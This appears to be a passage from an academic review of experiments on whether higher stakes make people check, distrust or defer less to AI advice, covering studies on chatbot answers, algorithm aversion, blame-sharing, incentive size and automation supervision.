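All of these results are compatible with the view that people check when checking is worth the effort. The sums at stake were tiny, and where stakes clearly changed how people used the AI, the change was in the expected direction, with fewer requests, more overrides and more admissions of ignorance.

Suppose a participant in Shaw and Nave's third study values her time at $12 an hour, or 10 cents per half minute. If she thinks one in ten of the chatbot's answers is wrong, spending half a minute checking a puzzle for a 20-cent error gains her at most 2 cents on average, leaving aside the lottery. If she knows that half of its answers are wrong, the gain rises to at most 10 cents, just enough to cover her time. In the film experiments, a person could earn at most 60 cents from all six questions together.

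Overestimating the AI's accuracy could explain much of the rest. In Study 2, people with stakes but no AI rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average, and people with stakes and AI rated it at 73.5. If these ratings are roughly how likely people thought they were to be right, those with AI were well above the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice that is usually wrong can't be sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know it was usually wrong, and their experience of chatbots had probably taught them to expect better.

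Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Without stakes, people gave far fewer right answers with AI than without it, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. This doesn't necessarily mean they had stopped thinking. In Study 2, people with neither AI nor stakes rated their confidence at only 29.6. Someone that unsure has good reason to prefer a chatbot's answer if they think it is right more than a third of the time.

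People can also be selective about when they rely on AI, even for very small sums, if they have some idea how reliable it is. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 60 people earned £0.06 for each distorted photograph they classified correctly, and saw how confident the AI was about each one. They accepted the AI's answer without attempting the task on 73% of the photographs where the AI did better than people, but on only 22% of those where people did better. The experiment measured reliance, not checking, but these people still used some judgment about when to defer to the AI.

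### What each side has to explain

The cost-benefit view explains the film results better than the puzzle results. Checking a detail in a film means finding the film or a picture from it, but a person can often test a puzzle answer in seconds. For example, if the ball costs 10p, the bat costs £1.10 and the total is £1.20, which is too much. People in the bonus group also received feedback that showed them some of the chatbot's errors, and they evidently made an effort when they worked on a puzzle without the chatbot. Yet when they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 58% of the time.

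People were more confident in their answers with the chatbot than without it (82.2% compared with 77.5%), and about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. It looks as though the chatbot's answer had removed their doubts, as Shaw and Nave suggest. A defender of the view can say that effort is worth less when there is already an answer to fall back on, because a person who doesn't think will probably fall for the trick without the chatbot but has a fair chance of being right with it. This may be true, but if people had knowingly been taking a chance on an unreliable source to save effort, they should have felt less sure of their answers.

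Those who hold that deference survives higher stakes have to explain why such small sums changed anything. If a fluent answer ends deliberation, ten cents shouldn't restart it or make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaw and Nave reply that incentives and feedback reactivate deliberation. Marcoccia and colleagues similarly conclude that AI makes people less willing to use their own judgment, not less able. These replies are reasonable, but they bring the two views much closer together. If surrender is a matter of degree and shrinks when people are paid for accuracy, defenders of the view need to say how much surrender should remain at a given level of stakes. Otherwise they can count any remaining errors as surrender, just as their opponents can always say the stakes were too low.

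Some differences between people fit either account. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to. On one account, those who trusted AI more were more prone to surrender, and those who enjoy thinking were less so. On the other, those who trusted AI more thought errors were rare, and those who enjoy thinking found it less of a burden.

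An experiment could separate the two views by telling people the AI's true error rate, paying them for accuracy without giving feedback, and recording every search and calculation. The payments would have to be much larger than 20 cents to make checking clearly worth the effort. If people who knew that half the answers were wrong still accepted them without checking, that would be strong evidence against the cost-benefit view. If most of them checked, the deference in these experiments would seem to come more from a mixture of small rewards and too much faith in the AI.

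## The view that stakes change whom people trust

On the third view, stakes mainly affect whose answer people want, while the first two views are about how closely people examine an AI answer they already have. The man with the tablets may rely on a chatbot for a film's release date but ring a pharmacist about the ibuprofen without asking the chatbot. He chose his adviser carefully, but he didn't check any of the chatbot's answers.

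### Six services with the same odds

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that sells a service. Each student saw one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The algorithm always had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided whether it did, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts. The students could see the cards, so they had little reason to doubt the odds.

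Before choosing, the students rated how serious the decision was, from 0 to 10. Filiz and colleagues predicted that students with a serious decision would think harder and choose the better option more often, but those students chose it less often.

| Service | Average seriousness | Students | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 24 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 25 | 48% |
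| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 22 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 23 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 24 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 25 | 24% |

Of the students, 49% chose the experts for the three more serious services and 29% did for the other three (p = 0.014). The sample is small, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 36 percentage points. Across all the students, each extra point of seriousness was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of choosing the algorithm.

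Choosing the algorithm was worth 0.7 × €4, or €2.80 on average, and choosing the experts 0.6 × €4, or €2.40. Choosing the experts cost a student an average of €0.40, whatever the service. The view that people check when checking is worth the effort can't easily explain this choice, because the experts were less accurate and choosing them saved no effort. Concern for the imaginary patients doesn't explain it either, since the experts would have failed on 40 scans in every 100 and the algorithm on 30. Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people avoided the algorithm most where avoiding it would do the most harm.

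But the serious consequences were imaginary and fell on other people, and the students' pay didn't depend on how serious the scenario was. Expressing the opinion that a computer shouldn't judge criminal cases also cost a student only forty cents. Filiz and colleagues doubt that a bigger payment for the serious services would have changed the result, but they didn't test this.

The students also had nothing to check. They saw only two providers and their success rates, with no diagnosis or forecast. The experiment therefore shows whom people choose to rely on but doesn't test whether they would check an answer.

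### Seriousness or the kind of task

The six services differ in more than seriousness. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of dividing them into two groups of three, and the split by seriousness gave the largest difference. The next largest came from separating the services that computers already commonly perform from the rest (p = 0.056). With so few students, the experiment can't clearly distinguish these two explanations. A third possible explanation is that some of the services involve moral trade-offs. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people object to algorithms making such decisions, and judging a criminal case plausibly involves a moral trade-off, unlike forecasting the weather.

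Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), a summary of the same research, they add that people also seem less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher, but they treat how objective a task seems as the main influence.

In one experiment, Castelo and colleagues compared how often people clicked on advertisements for advice. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked when the adviser was human and 1.6% when it was an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Bad financial advice usually does more harm than bad dating advice, yet people avoided the algorithm mainly for dating. In the experiment by Filiz and colleagues, however, three-quarters of the students who considered a dating service chose the algorithm. Perhaps they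 did so because they knew its success rate, though Castelo and colleagues report that people tend to discount such evidence for subjective tasks.

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that, on average, people trusted AI about equally with consequential and inconsequential tasks. They had 221 people rate how consequential 27 tasks were, and asked 417 people how much they would trust AI with each. Socially conservative people trusted AI slightly less with the consequential tasks. But all six inconsequential tasks involved art, humour or personal taste, such as writing a song or recommending a restaurant. People tend to distrust algorithms with such tasks anyway, which could have hidden a loss of trust at higher stakes.

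A better comparison changes the stakes but keeps the task the same. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, did this with 600 people who played a manager assigning projects to a human worker or an AI. Participants saw how accurate each was, how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work, and whether its stakes were low, medium or high. Enjoyment was scored on a scale with a maximum of 100. When the human was ten percentage points less accurate, it took about 30 points of enjoyment to offset the difference at low stakes and about 61 at high stakes.

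So higher stakes made people give more weight to accuracy, as Filiz and colleagues had expected of their students. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a manager could care more about accuracy and still prefer the human for some other reason. Both results would also make sense if the students were reacting to the idea of a computer judging a criminal rather than to the stakes themselves, since a project labelled "high stakes" doesn't bring to mind a patient or a prisoner.

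### Someone to blame

People may also choose an adviser partly to share responsibility if things go wrong. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) gave people hypothetical medical and financial decisions and offered them a human or an algorithmic adviser. People saw the human adviser as more responsible, and this affected which adviser they preferred. Some read a disclaimer that made it harder to pass responsibility to the adviser. The disclaimer changed how responsible they thought the human was, but not how responsible they thought the algorithm was.

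If people want to share responsibility, they should want to share it more when the possible harm is greater, which would explain why they might turn to human advisers when the stakes are high. Gazit and colleagues didn't compare serious decisions with trivial ones, so they didn't test this. Participants also rated the advisers' responsibility before choosing between them, which may have prompted them to think about blame.

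*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) tested what happens when an adviser can take the blame. It asked 143 managers to forecast sales of walking frames. Each manager received the same poor forecast, from either a marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. Managers whose final forecast was off by more than 10% normally had to justify themselves in writing, but some were exempt if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

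With the human expert, this excuse reduced the average adjustment from 5.1% to 2.8%. With the AI, the average adjustment was 5.2% without the excuse and 6.0% with it. The evidence that the excuse worked differently for the two advisers is only suggestive (p = 0.059). The excuse offered the same protection in both cases, but managers seem to have used it only with the expert. Perhaps they doubted that a superior would accept the AI's advice as an excuse.

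This experiment also suggests that moving to a human adviser can reduce scrutiny. The forecasting method was unsuitable for growing sales, and managers could see five years of figures that might have revealed the problem. Those who could blame the human expert changed the forecast less and made slightly larger errors (18.4%, compared with 17.0% for those who could not). Aschauer and colleagues recorded how much managers adjusted the forecast, not how carefully they studied the figures, so this is evidence about reliance. But if people turn to a human they can blame when a decision is serious, they may examine that person's advice less closely than they would have examined the AI's.

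People can also assign some of the blame to a machine. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people see even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they give active assistants more credit than blame. According to *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), input from an AI makes its user seem less responsible for racial bias. *Me and the Other*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes a study in which managers' sense of responsibility differed between working with an AI and working with a human only when the scenario breached ethical norms.

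Responsibility could therefore push people toward a human expert or toward software, depending on whom they have to answer to. A manager who consulted a respected specialist can point to that advice if the decision goes wrong. But if the company requires staff to follow its software, a manager may be safer following it, because they would have to explain any departure from it. The man with the tablets answers mainly to himself, so blame may matter less to him than regret.

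### Attitudes since ChatGPT

Filiz and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and people have since had much more experience of asking AI for advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human adviser, by about 0.9 standard deviations.

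Average donations didn't differ clearly between the three groups. When chatbots and human advisers suggested an amount, it was almost the same (about £37 and £36), so this result doesn't show that people ignored the adviser they trusted more. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, not experts. Someone who prefers a chatbot to a stranger for advice about a donation could easily still prefer a pharmacist to a chatbot for a question about tablets.

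More capable AI doesn't automatically attract more users, either. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), participants showed little interest in AI help with decision tasks, even after learning that language models had outperformed them. Neither study varied the stakes, so they can't show whether people still turn away from AI on serious questions.

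Respondents to a survey in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) said that most of the qualities it listed would affect their trust in an AI more in high-stakes areas than in low-stakes ones. This suggests that they hold AI to a stricter standard when more depends on it, which isn't the same as preferring a human whatever the AI can do.

### When avoiding AI makes sense

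The students knew the algorithm was better, but the man with the tablets doesn't know how often chatbots are wrong about drug interactions, and he may reasonably think a pharmacist is wrong less often. Suppose he believes the pharmacist is right 98% of the time and the chatbot 95%, and he would pay £3 to avoid the time and trouble of ringing the pharmacist. The call lowers his chance of a wrong answer by three percentage points, so it is worthwhile if he would pay more than £100 to avoid a wrong answer. He should therefore ask the chatbot about the film and the pharmacist about the tablets.

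This is the cost-benefit view applied to the choice of adviser. If people turn to human experts for serious questions, they may be spending more time or money to get a better answer. The result from Filiz and colleagues is harder to explain this way because the human experts in their study performed worse than the algorithm.

Not knowing the chatbot's accuracy isn't in itself a reason to avoid it for a single question. If its accuracy on questions like his is equally likely to be 90% or 100%, he has a 95% chance of a right answer, just as if he knew its accuracy was 95%. The uncertainty matters more to a hospital that plans to use an AI on 1,000 scans. With the same two possible accuracies, the AI would make either about 100 errors or none, whereas doctors known to be 95% accurate would make about 50. A hospital that could cope with 50 errors but not 100 has good reason to prefer the doctors,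 at least until it has tested the AI on a smaller set of scans.

Avoiding AI also has a drawback if the person's beliefs about it are wrong. Someone who never asks AI serious questions won't find out how well it answers them, and may go on using a less accurate adviser for years.

### Telling avoidance from checking

The man is checking the chatbot if he rings the pharmacist to test an answer it gave him, but avoiding it if he rings instead of asking it. A survey that asks only whether people would consult a professional doesn't distinguish between the two. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people considering serious health and money decisions described ChatGPT as a supplement to human expertise and verifiable sources, which could involve both checking and avoidance.

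When people see the AI's answers, researchers can look at which ones they reject to help distinguish distrust from checking, as in the puzzle experiment by Shaw and Nave. In the table's hypothetical example, people follow 80% of all answers at low stakes.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 80% | 80% |
| High stakes, more distrust but no checking | 50% | 50% |
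| High stakes, checks that catch 60% of errors | 80% | 32% |

In terms of the measures introduced earlier, distrust raises RSR but lowers RAIR, whereas good checking raises RSR without lowering RAIR.

Final answers alone don't show whether people checked the advice they received. In a better experiment, researchers would ask everyone the same kind of question, vary only the stakes, and let participants consult a chatbot, a human expert or both. The researchers would also need to record whom participants asked first, and whether those who asked both used the second adviser to check the first one's advice.

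## Whether extra effort under higher stakes catches more AI errors

A careful check can still miss an error. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells the man that ibuprofen is safe with his blood-pressure tablets, and he reads the whole leaflet to make sure. The leaflet warns about "NSAIDs", but he doesn't know that ibuprofen is one, so after ten minutes of checking he takes the pill anyway. In the rule given earlier (check when p × q × L > c), a larger loss L makes a check more worthwhile but doesn't raise q, which measures how good the check is at finding errors.

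Two experiments on whether people handle AI advice better when more depends on it led to opposite conclusions. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes: Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, concluded that they do. Johnson, who used the imaginary disease described earlier, concluded in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (2025) that people with more at stake take longer and follow more wrong advice. Both experiments measured reliance on the advice, but neither recorded what people looked at, so decision time is the only hint of their effort.

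### Fake hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. For each review, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI was 86% accurate in general testing, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on about half. They didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was or whether their answers were right.

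In their first experiment, Haduong and Smith analysed data from 85 people. One group earned a fixed sum, while the other could also earn a bonus that shrank with each mistake. The bonus started at $2 and fell by $0.80 per wrong answer on eight of the reviews, and started at $1 and fell by $0.10 per wrong answer on the other eight. In a second experiment, with 76 people, the researchers also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

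The table compares people who could earn the bonus with people on fixed pay. The effect size r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no difference.

| Experiment | Cost of a mistake | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | $0.80 | Higher (p = 0.008, r = 0.023) | No difference (p = 0.995) |
| No highlighting | $0.10 | No clear difference (p = 0.530) | Lower (p = 0.013, r = −0.021) |
| Highlighting | $0.80 | No clear difference (p = 0.553) | Lower (no p-value given) |
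| Highlighting | $0.10 | No clear difference (p = 0.261) | Lower (p = 0.009, r = −0.024) |

The only improvement over fixed pay was that people switched to the AI's right answers slightly more often (a higher RAIR) when a mistake cost $0.80. They were no better than people on fixed pay at resisting its wrong answers. Haduong and Smith report that people resisted wrong advice more often on the $0.80 reviews than on the $0.10 ones, but that is because performance on the $0.10 reviews had fallen below that of people on fixed pay. Across both experiments, people who could earn the bonus were slightly worse at resisting wrong advice than people on fixed pay (their RSR was lower by 0.03, standard error 0.01).

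The p-values also look too small for such tiny effects. In a comparison of 45 people with 40, an r of 0.023 would give a p-value of about 0.86. The researchers probably treated every judgment as a separate observation. Judgments by the same person tend to be alike, so this would make the evidence look stronger than it is. When they used one RAIR value per person, the difference in the first experiment was 0.03 with a standard error of 0.02, which could easily be chance.

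The average RSR also seems hard to reconcile with how rarely people changed their answers. In the first experiment, RSR was about 0.07 with the bonus and 0.09 without it. By the usual definition, that would mean people gave up more than 90% of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Yet they changed only 16.3% of all their answers with the bonus and 11.6% without it.

Final accuracy in the first experiment was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus. In the second, it was 49% for both groups. Guessing at random would have given 50%. People in the first experiment spent an average of 69.2 seconds considering the AI's advice when a mistake cost $0.80 and 62.6 seconds when it cost $0.10. The gap was larger when the advice was wrong (66.5 and 56.0 seconds), but times varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant.

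The payment scheme may explain part of this. Each mistake on a high-stakes review cost $0.80, so three mistakes used up the whole $2 bonus. Haduong and Smith suggest that the risk of losing everything made people more cautious on those reviews. But about 86% of people who guessed on all eight reviews would make at least three mistakes, and any further mistakes would cost them nothing. On average, getting one more review wrong would cost a guesser about 12 cents on the high-stakes reviews, compared with 10 cents on the low-stakes ones.

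Given how participants performed, the real stakes of the two sets of reviews were therefore nearly the same, but the perceived stakes could still have differed. Someone who thought she was right 90% of the time would have expected a mistake on a high-stakes review to cost her about 73 cents.

Haduong and Smith also rejected about three-quarters of all submissions because people failed attention checks, were distracted, or used AI to answer the written questions. The remaining participants were probably more careful than most people, so a bonus may have done less to make them try harder.

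### X-rays of imaginary animals

Johnson's participants examined X-rays of Blockies, imaginary animals made of blocks. A Blocky is sick if it has at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine or stretched arms. Participants read a tutorial, practised with feedback, and diagnosed 40 X-rays alone. They then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI, which was wrong on 12. Johnson analysed data from 52 people, 24 with low stakes and 28 with high stakes.

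| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Mild, with simple treatment | Life-threatening, with invasive and costly treatment |
| Largest bonus | £1.50 | £4.50 |
| Accuracy needed for part of the bonus | 60% | 75% |
| Accuracy needed for the full bonus | 75% | 90% |
| Reminders during the task | No | Yes |

The AI's recommendations improved accuracy in both groups, but the high-stakes group did no better than the low-stakes group and accepted more of the wrong recommendations (r = 0.27). The two groups took about equally long when people worked alone. Both were faster with the AI, but the high-stakes group was slower than the low-stakes group (d = 0.44, or a little under half a standard deviation). Johnson infers that the high-stakes group put more effort into examining the AI's recommendations but still handled the wrong ones less well.

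The bonus rules make this result more surprising. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right on 28 of the 40 X-rays, or 70%, which would have earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but nothing in the high-stakes group. Participants had also seen the AI make mistakes during practice. So the high-stakes group had more reason to look for errors, unless they thought they couldn't reach the 75% needed for the bonus and so had no financial reason to try.

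The evidence for both effects is weak. Johnson compared the groups on four measures of performance and found a significant difference only in overreliance. The more measures a study compares, the more likely one is to differ by chance. Johnson also reports the difference in time as significant, but with groups of 24 and 28, a d of 0.44 would normally give a two-sided p-value of about 0.12.

Even if both differences are real, any of the features in the table could have caused them. The high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake, since both groups rated the task as equally important.

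### Why the two experiments might disagree

The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions. Higher stakes didn't improve accuracy in either experiment, and neither experiment showed that people with higher stakes resisted wrong advice better than people with fixed pay or low stakes. Haduong and Smith base their positive conclusion largely on a small increase in how often people accepted right advice, while Johnson's negative conclusion is based largely on an increase in how often they accepted wrong advice. Both increases could occur simply because people followed the AI more.

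Extra effort can only help if people are able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A person who can't tell when it is wrong rejects a share x of its answers at random. Rejecting a wrong answer gives her the right one, and rejecting a right answer gives her the wrong one, so her accuracy is

a × (1 − x) + (1 − a) × x

If a is 0.5, as it was for the hotel reviews, her average accuracy is 50% whatever x is, so she scores the same whether she deliberates over every answer or copies them all. If a is 0.7, as it was for the X-rays, she averages 70% by copying every answer and 62% by rejecting a fifth of them.

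People seem to have had almost no way to spot the AI's errors on the hotel reviews, since their final accuracy was no better than chance. Errors in the mazes were easy to see because a wrong path went through a wall, and higher pay reduced overreliance on the AI. The film questions studied by Marcoccia and colleagues fall somewhere in between, since higher stakes helped people reject some of the AI's wrong answers.

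The formula might also explain why Johnson's high-stakes group accepted more wrong recommendations. If people thought they couldn't beat the AI, the best way to be accurate was to follow it more often, including when it was wrong. But then they should also have accepted more of its right recommendations, and the groups did not differ significantly on those. The experiment was probably too small to settle the question.

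The AI's recommendation may also have affected what people saw when they looked for longer. Most Blockies have a somewhat bent spine, and only a strong bend is a symptom. Someone who has just read that an animal is sick may look again at a moderate bend and decide it is strong. Extra time would then help them find support for the recommendation, whether or not it was right. Neither experiment tested this, but it would explain how people could work harder and catch fewer errors.

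A deadline can also put pressure on people, but unlike higher stakes, it leaves them less time to check. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people matched faces with the help of a simulated recognition system, and relied on it more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell from its initial level by 44.4% under high time pressure and 31.1% under low time pressure. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level of pressure. In an emergency, high stakes may give a doctor more reason to check an AI's answer, but the deadline may leave no time to do so.

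Finally, the disagreement could be due to chance. The effects in the hotel experiment are tiny, and those in the X-ray experiment are imprecisely estimated. Repeating either experiment with several hundred people could easily show no effect of stakes, or a small one in the opposite direction.

### Recording checks under simulated danger

Researchers in Berlin used virtual reality to make a mistake feel dangerous. Their 65 participants played technicians on another planet who had to cross a ramp to repair a transmitter. First they had to work out whether the atmosphere would damage the ramp and, if so, which coating would protect it. If they chose wrongly, the ramp cracked, and they appeared to fall unless they retreated quickly. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in some rounds and 70 metres in others.

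An automated system gave 34 of the participants a full diagnosis of the atmosphere. They could verify it by opening readings on a control panel, usually two, and the researchers recorded how many of the necessary readings each person opened. The other 31 participants got only a partial diagnosis, so they had to open readings to complete it.

People with the full diagnosis checked more of the necessary readings at the more dangerous height of 70 metres than at half a metre. They also took longer, at 42.6 seconds a round compared with 38.7. Their checking declined over the session at both heights, but much less at 70 metres. Even there, they opened fewer readings than the group with the partial diagnosis. They rated their trust in the system about the same at both heights.

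This is better evidence that risk increases checking than either of the bonus experiments, because participants clearly felt that the higher ramp was riskier and each person worked at both heights. But the automated system was always right, so there were no errors to catch, and the extra checks didn't make diagnoses more accurate. The researchers also left out three people who never verified the system, and they had told participants to always verify it, an instruction that someone using a chatbot at home usually doesn't get.

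The fear also wore off, and by the last round participants rated the high ramp as less risky than they had at first. Repeated exposure might also reduce the fear of someone who asks a chatbot about their health every week and never seems to come to harm, though the experiment was too short to show how far the fear would fall.

People can respond to the penalty for errors even when they feel no physical danger. In a counting task, 16 younger and 16 older adults could accept an imperfect aid's count or count for themselves. When mistakes carried a larger penalty, they less often accepted the aid's count without checking it themselves, although the older adults changed their behaviour less.

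*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes an experiment in which 40 people sat in a driving simulator while an automated system drove. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Eye-tracking glasses showed how closely they supervised the system. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted towards the lane marking, and the researchers said that half of the participants' pay depended on how well they drove.

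| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Here higher risk lowered trust as well as increasing supervision. In the virtual reality study, the height of the ramp changed only the harm a mistake would do (L in the checking rule). The rainy drive raised both L and p, because the rain and the drifting gave drivers reason to think that the system might fail. Seeing the car drift is a good reason to trust it less even if nothing depends on the drive, so the driving experiment can't show how much of the extra supervision came from higher stakes.

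All the drivers also did the sunny drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this would have worked against their result, because drivers usually come to trust automation more as they use it. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the drifting.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers quickly started looking at the road more, but soon returned to about their earlier level. Their trust fell by about a third after a failure and took longer to recover. The researchers didn't vary risk in this drive, so it shows that people respond to an obvious failure, but not whether higher stakes would have helped them notice it sooner. A swerving car is also much easier to notice than a wrong sentence in a fluent answer.

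### Looking and noticing

People sometimes miss an error even after opening the information that reveals it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people supervising a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something went wrong, an automated aid named the fault. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking most faults required two to four of these readings, so the researchers could tell whether someone had seen enough to know that the aid was wrong.

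In earlier experiments with a similar simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed. A few had, and followed it anyway. From their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this can happen:

- The person doesn't look at enough information to find the error.
- The person sees that the information contradicts the aid but decides to believe the aid.
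- The person looks at the information without taking in what it means, which they call "looking-but-not-seeing".

Higher stakes seem most likely to help with the first problem, because people who care more about the result may open more readings. They may help with the second if people weigh the evidence more carefully. It is less clear that they would help with the third, since the person already believes she has checked. These are only guesses, because Manzey and colleagues didn't vary the stakes. They also describe a study in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on an aircraft even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

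The man with the leaflet read the warning and took it seriously, but he didn't know enough to apply it. Rereading it wouldn't help him, but ringing a pharmacist probably would, and might take less effort.

Some evidence from chatbots fits the idea that people can put more effort into checking without catching more errors. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, one group clicked on links much more often than the other, but its final answers were hardly more accurate. People may not have read the linked pages closely or been able to interpret them. Often an answer has no links, so users who want to check it have to find the evidence themselves. In the conversations studied by Biswas and Lin, 31.9% of the chatbot answers with something to check appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% included a web address, though the saved records may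 have lost some links.

People also have to decide which answers to check. One person in the survey by Ryser and colleagues checked answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". Another was more likely to check when a mistake would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, or when the answer seemed illogical. The first approach will miss any error that sounds plausible, however high the stakes, while the second gives the person a reason to check even an answer that sounds right. These are self-reports, so they don't show what either person actually does.

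People who check more sometimes make better decisions when the relevant information is available and easy to understand. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system that made some mistakes. The researchers recorded how long participants spent on the applicants' information and which parts they opened. Participants who looked more thoroughly chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may both look more thoroughly and judge applicants better.

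Kupfer and colleagues also told some participants that the system could make errors and others that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility didn't. Telling people they are responsible raises the stakes only weakly, since nobody would lose a job over the decision. But the result fits the rule for when to check, because the warning gave people more reason to expect an error.

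## How the size and form of an incentive change deference

Most experiments on AI advice compare only two levels of payment. They can show whether people behaved differently at those two levels, but not how people would behave at others.

Suppose a woman values the half minute that a check takes at 10 cents, and thinks that one in ten of an AI's answers is wrong and that a check would catch 60% of errors. By the rule given earlier, she should start checking when an error would cost her more than about $1.67. A researcher who offered her bonuses of 10 cents and $1 would conclude that stakes make no difference to her, and so would one who offered $5 and $50. A researcher who offered $1 and $5 would see her go from never checking to always checking. Thresholds vary, so the average rate of checking in a large group should rise more gradually, but it could still be flat over the range that one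 experiment covers. In the maze experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions for 50 cents than for one cent, but that result doesn't show what they would have done for $5.

### A bonus that made no clear difference

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) asked 1,994 people in the United States to predict whether people on real speed dates wanted to see their date again. Participants read about the two daters, made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their own. Everyone earned $1.50. About half could also earn 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4 over 40 predictions.

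Yin and colleagues mainly tested whether people trust a model more if they believe it is accurate. They told some participants nothing about its accuracy and told others it was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time. They added the bonus in case critics objected that unpaid participants hadn't tried.

What people read about the model's accuracy clearly affected how often they followed it. The bonus had no clear effect on how often people switched when the model disagreed with them (p = 0.11) or on how often their final predictions matched the model's (p = 0.30). It also had no clear effect after the halfway point, when everyone learned how accurate they and the model had been. With about 1,000 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, so any average effect was small.

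Yin and colleagues found no sign that the bonus widened the gap in deference between people who thought the model was 95% accurate and those who thought it was 60% accurate. This is evidence against two opposite effects having cancelled out. Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, whether people followed the model or ignored it, it should have increased deference in the first group and reduced it in the second, which would have widened the gap.

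Their measures also combine the model's right and wrong predictions. If the bonus had led people to accept more of the right ones and reject more of the wrong ones, the total might hardly have changed. So the experiment shows that a 10-cent bonus had little effect on how much people relied on the model, but not whether it helped them spot the model's mistakes. Nobody recorded how carefully people reread the daters' details. Participants had little financial reason to reread them, since becoming ten percentage points more accurate would have earned them an average of one extra cent per prediction. Yin and colleagues warn that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

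### Larger payments without AI

Economists and psychologists have tested a wider range of payments on tasks that don't involve AI. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which people earned nothing, a small amount or a larger amount for doing well. Most often, payment did not change average performance. When it did, the change usually came from introducing a payment rather than raising an existing one. Camerer and Hogarth gathered the studies informally and counted results without combining effect sizes, so this is only a rough pattern.

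Payment tended to help when it made people work harder and the extra effort improved their results. For example, Libby and Lipe (1992) showed people a list of 28 financial controls that an auditor might look for. People who earned 10 cents an item, with a $5 bonus for the best five, worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee. They recalled 12.0 controls compared with 9.8, but did hardly any better when they only had to recognise the controls on a new list (16.3 compared with 15.8).

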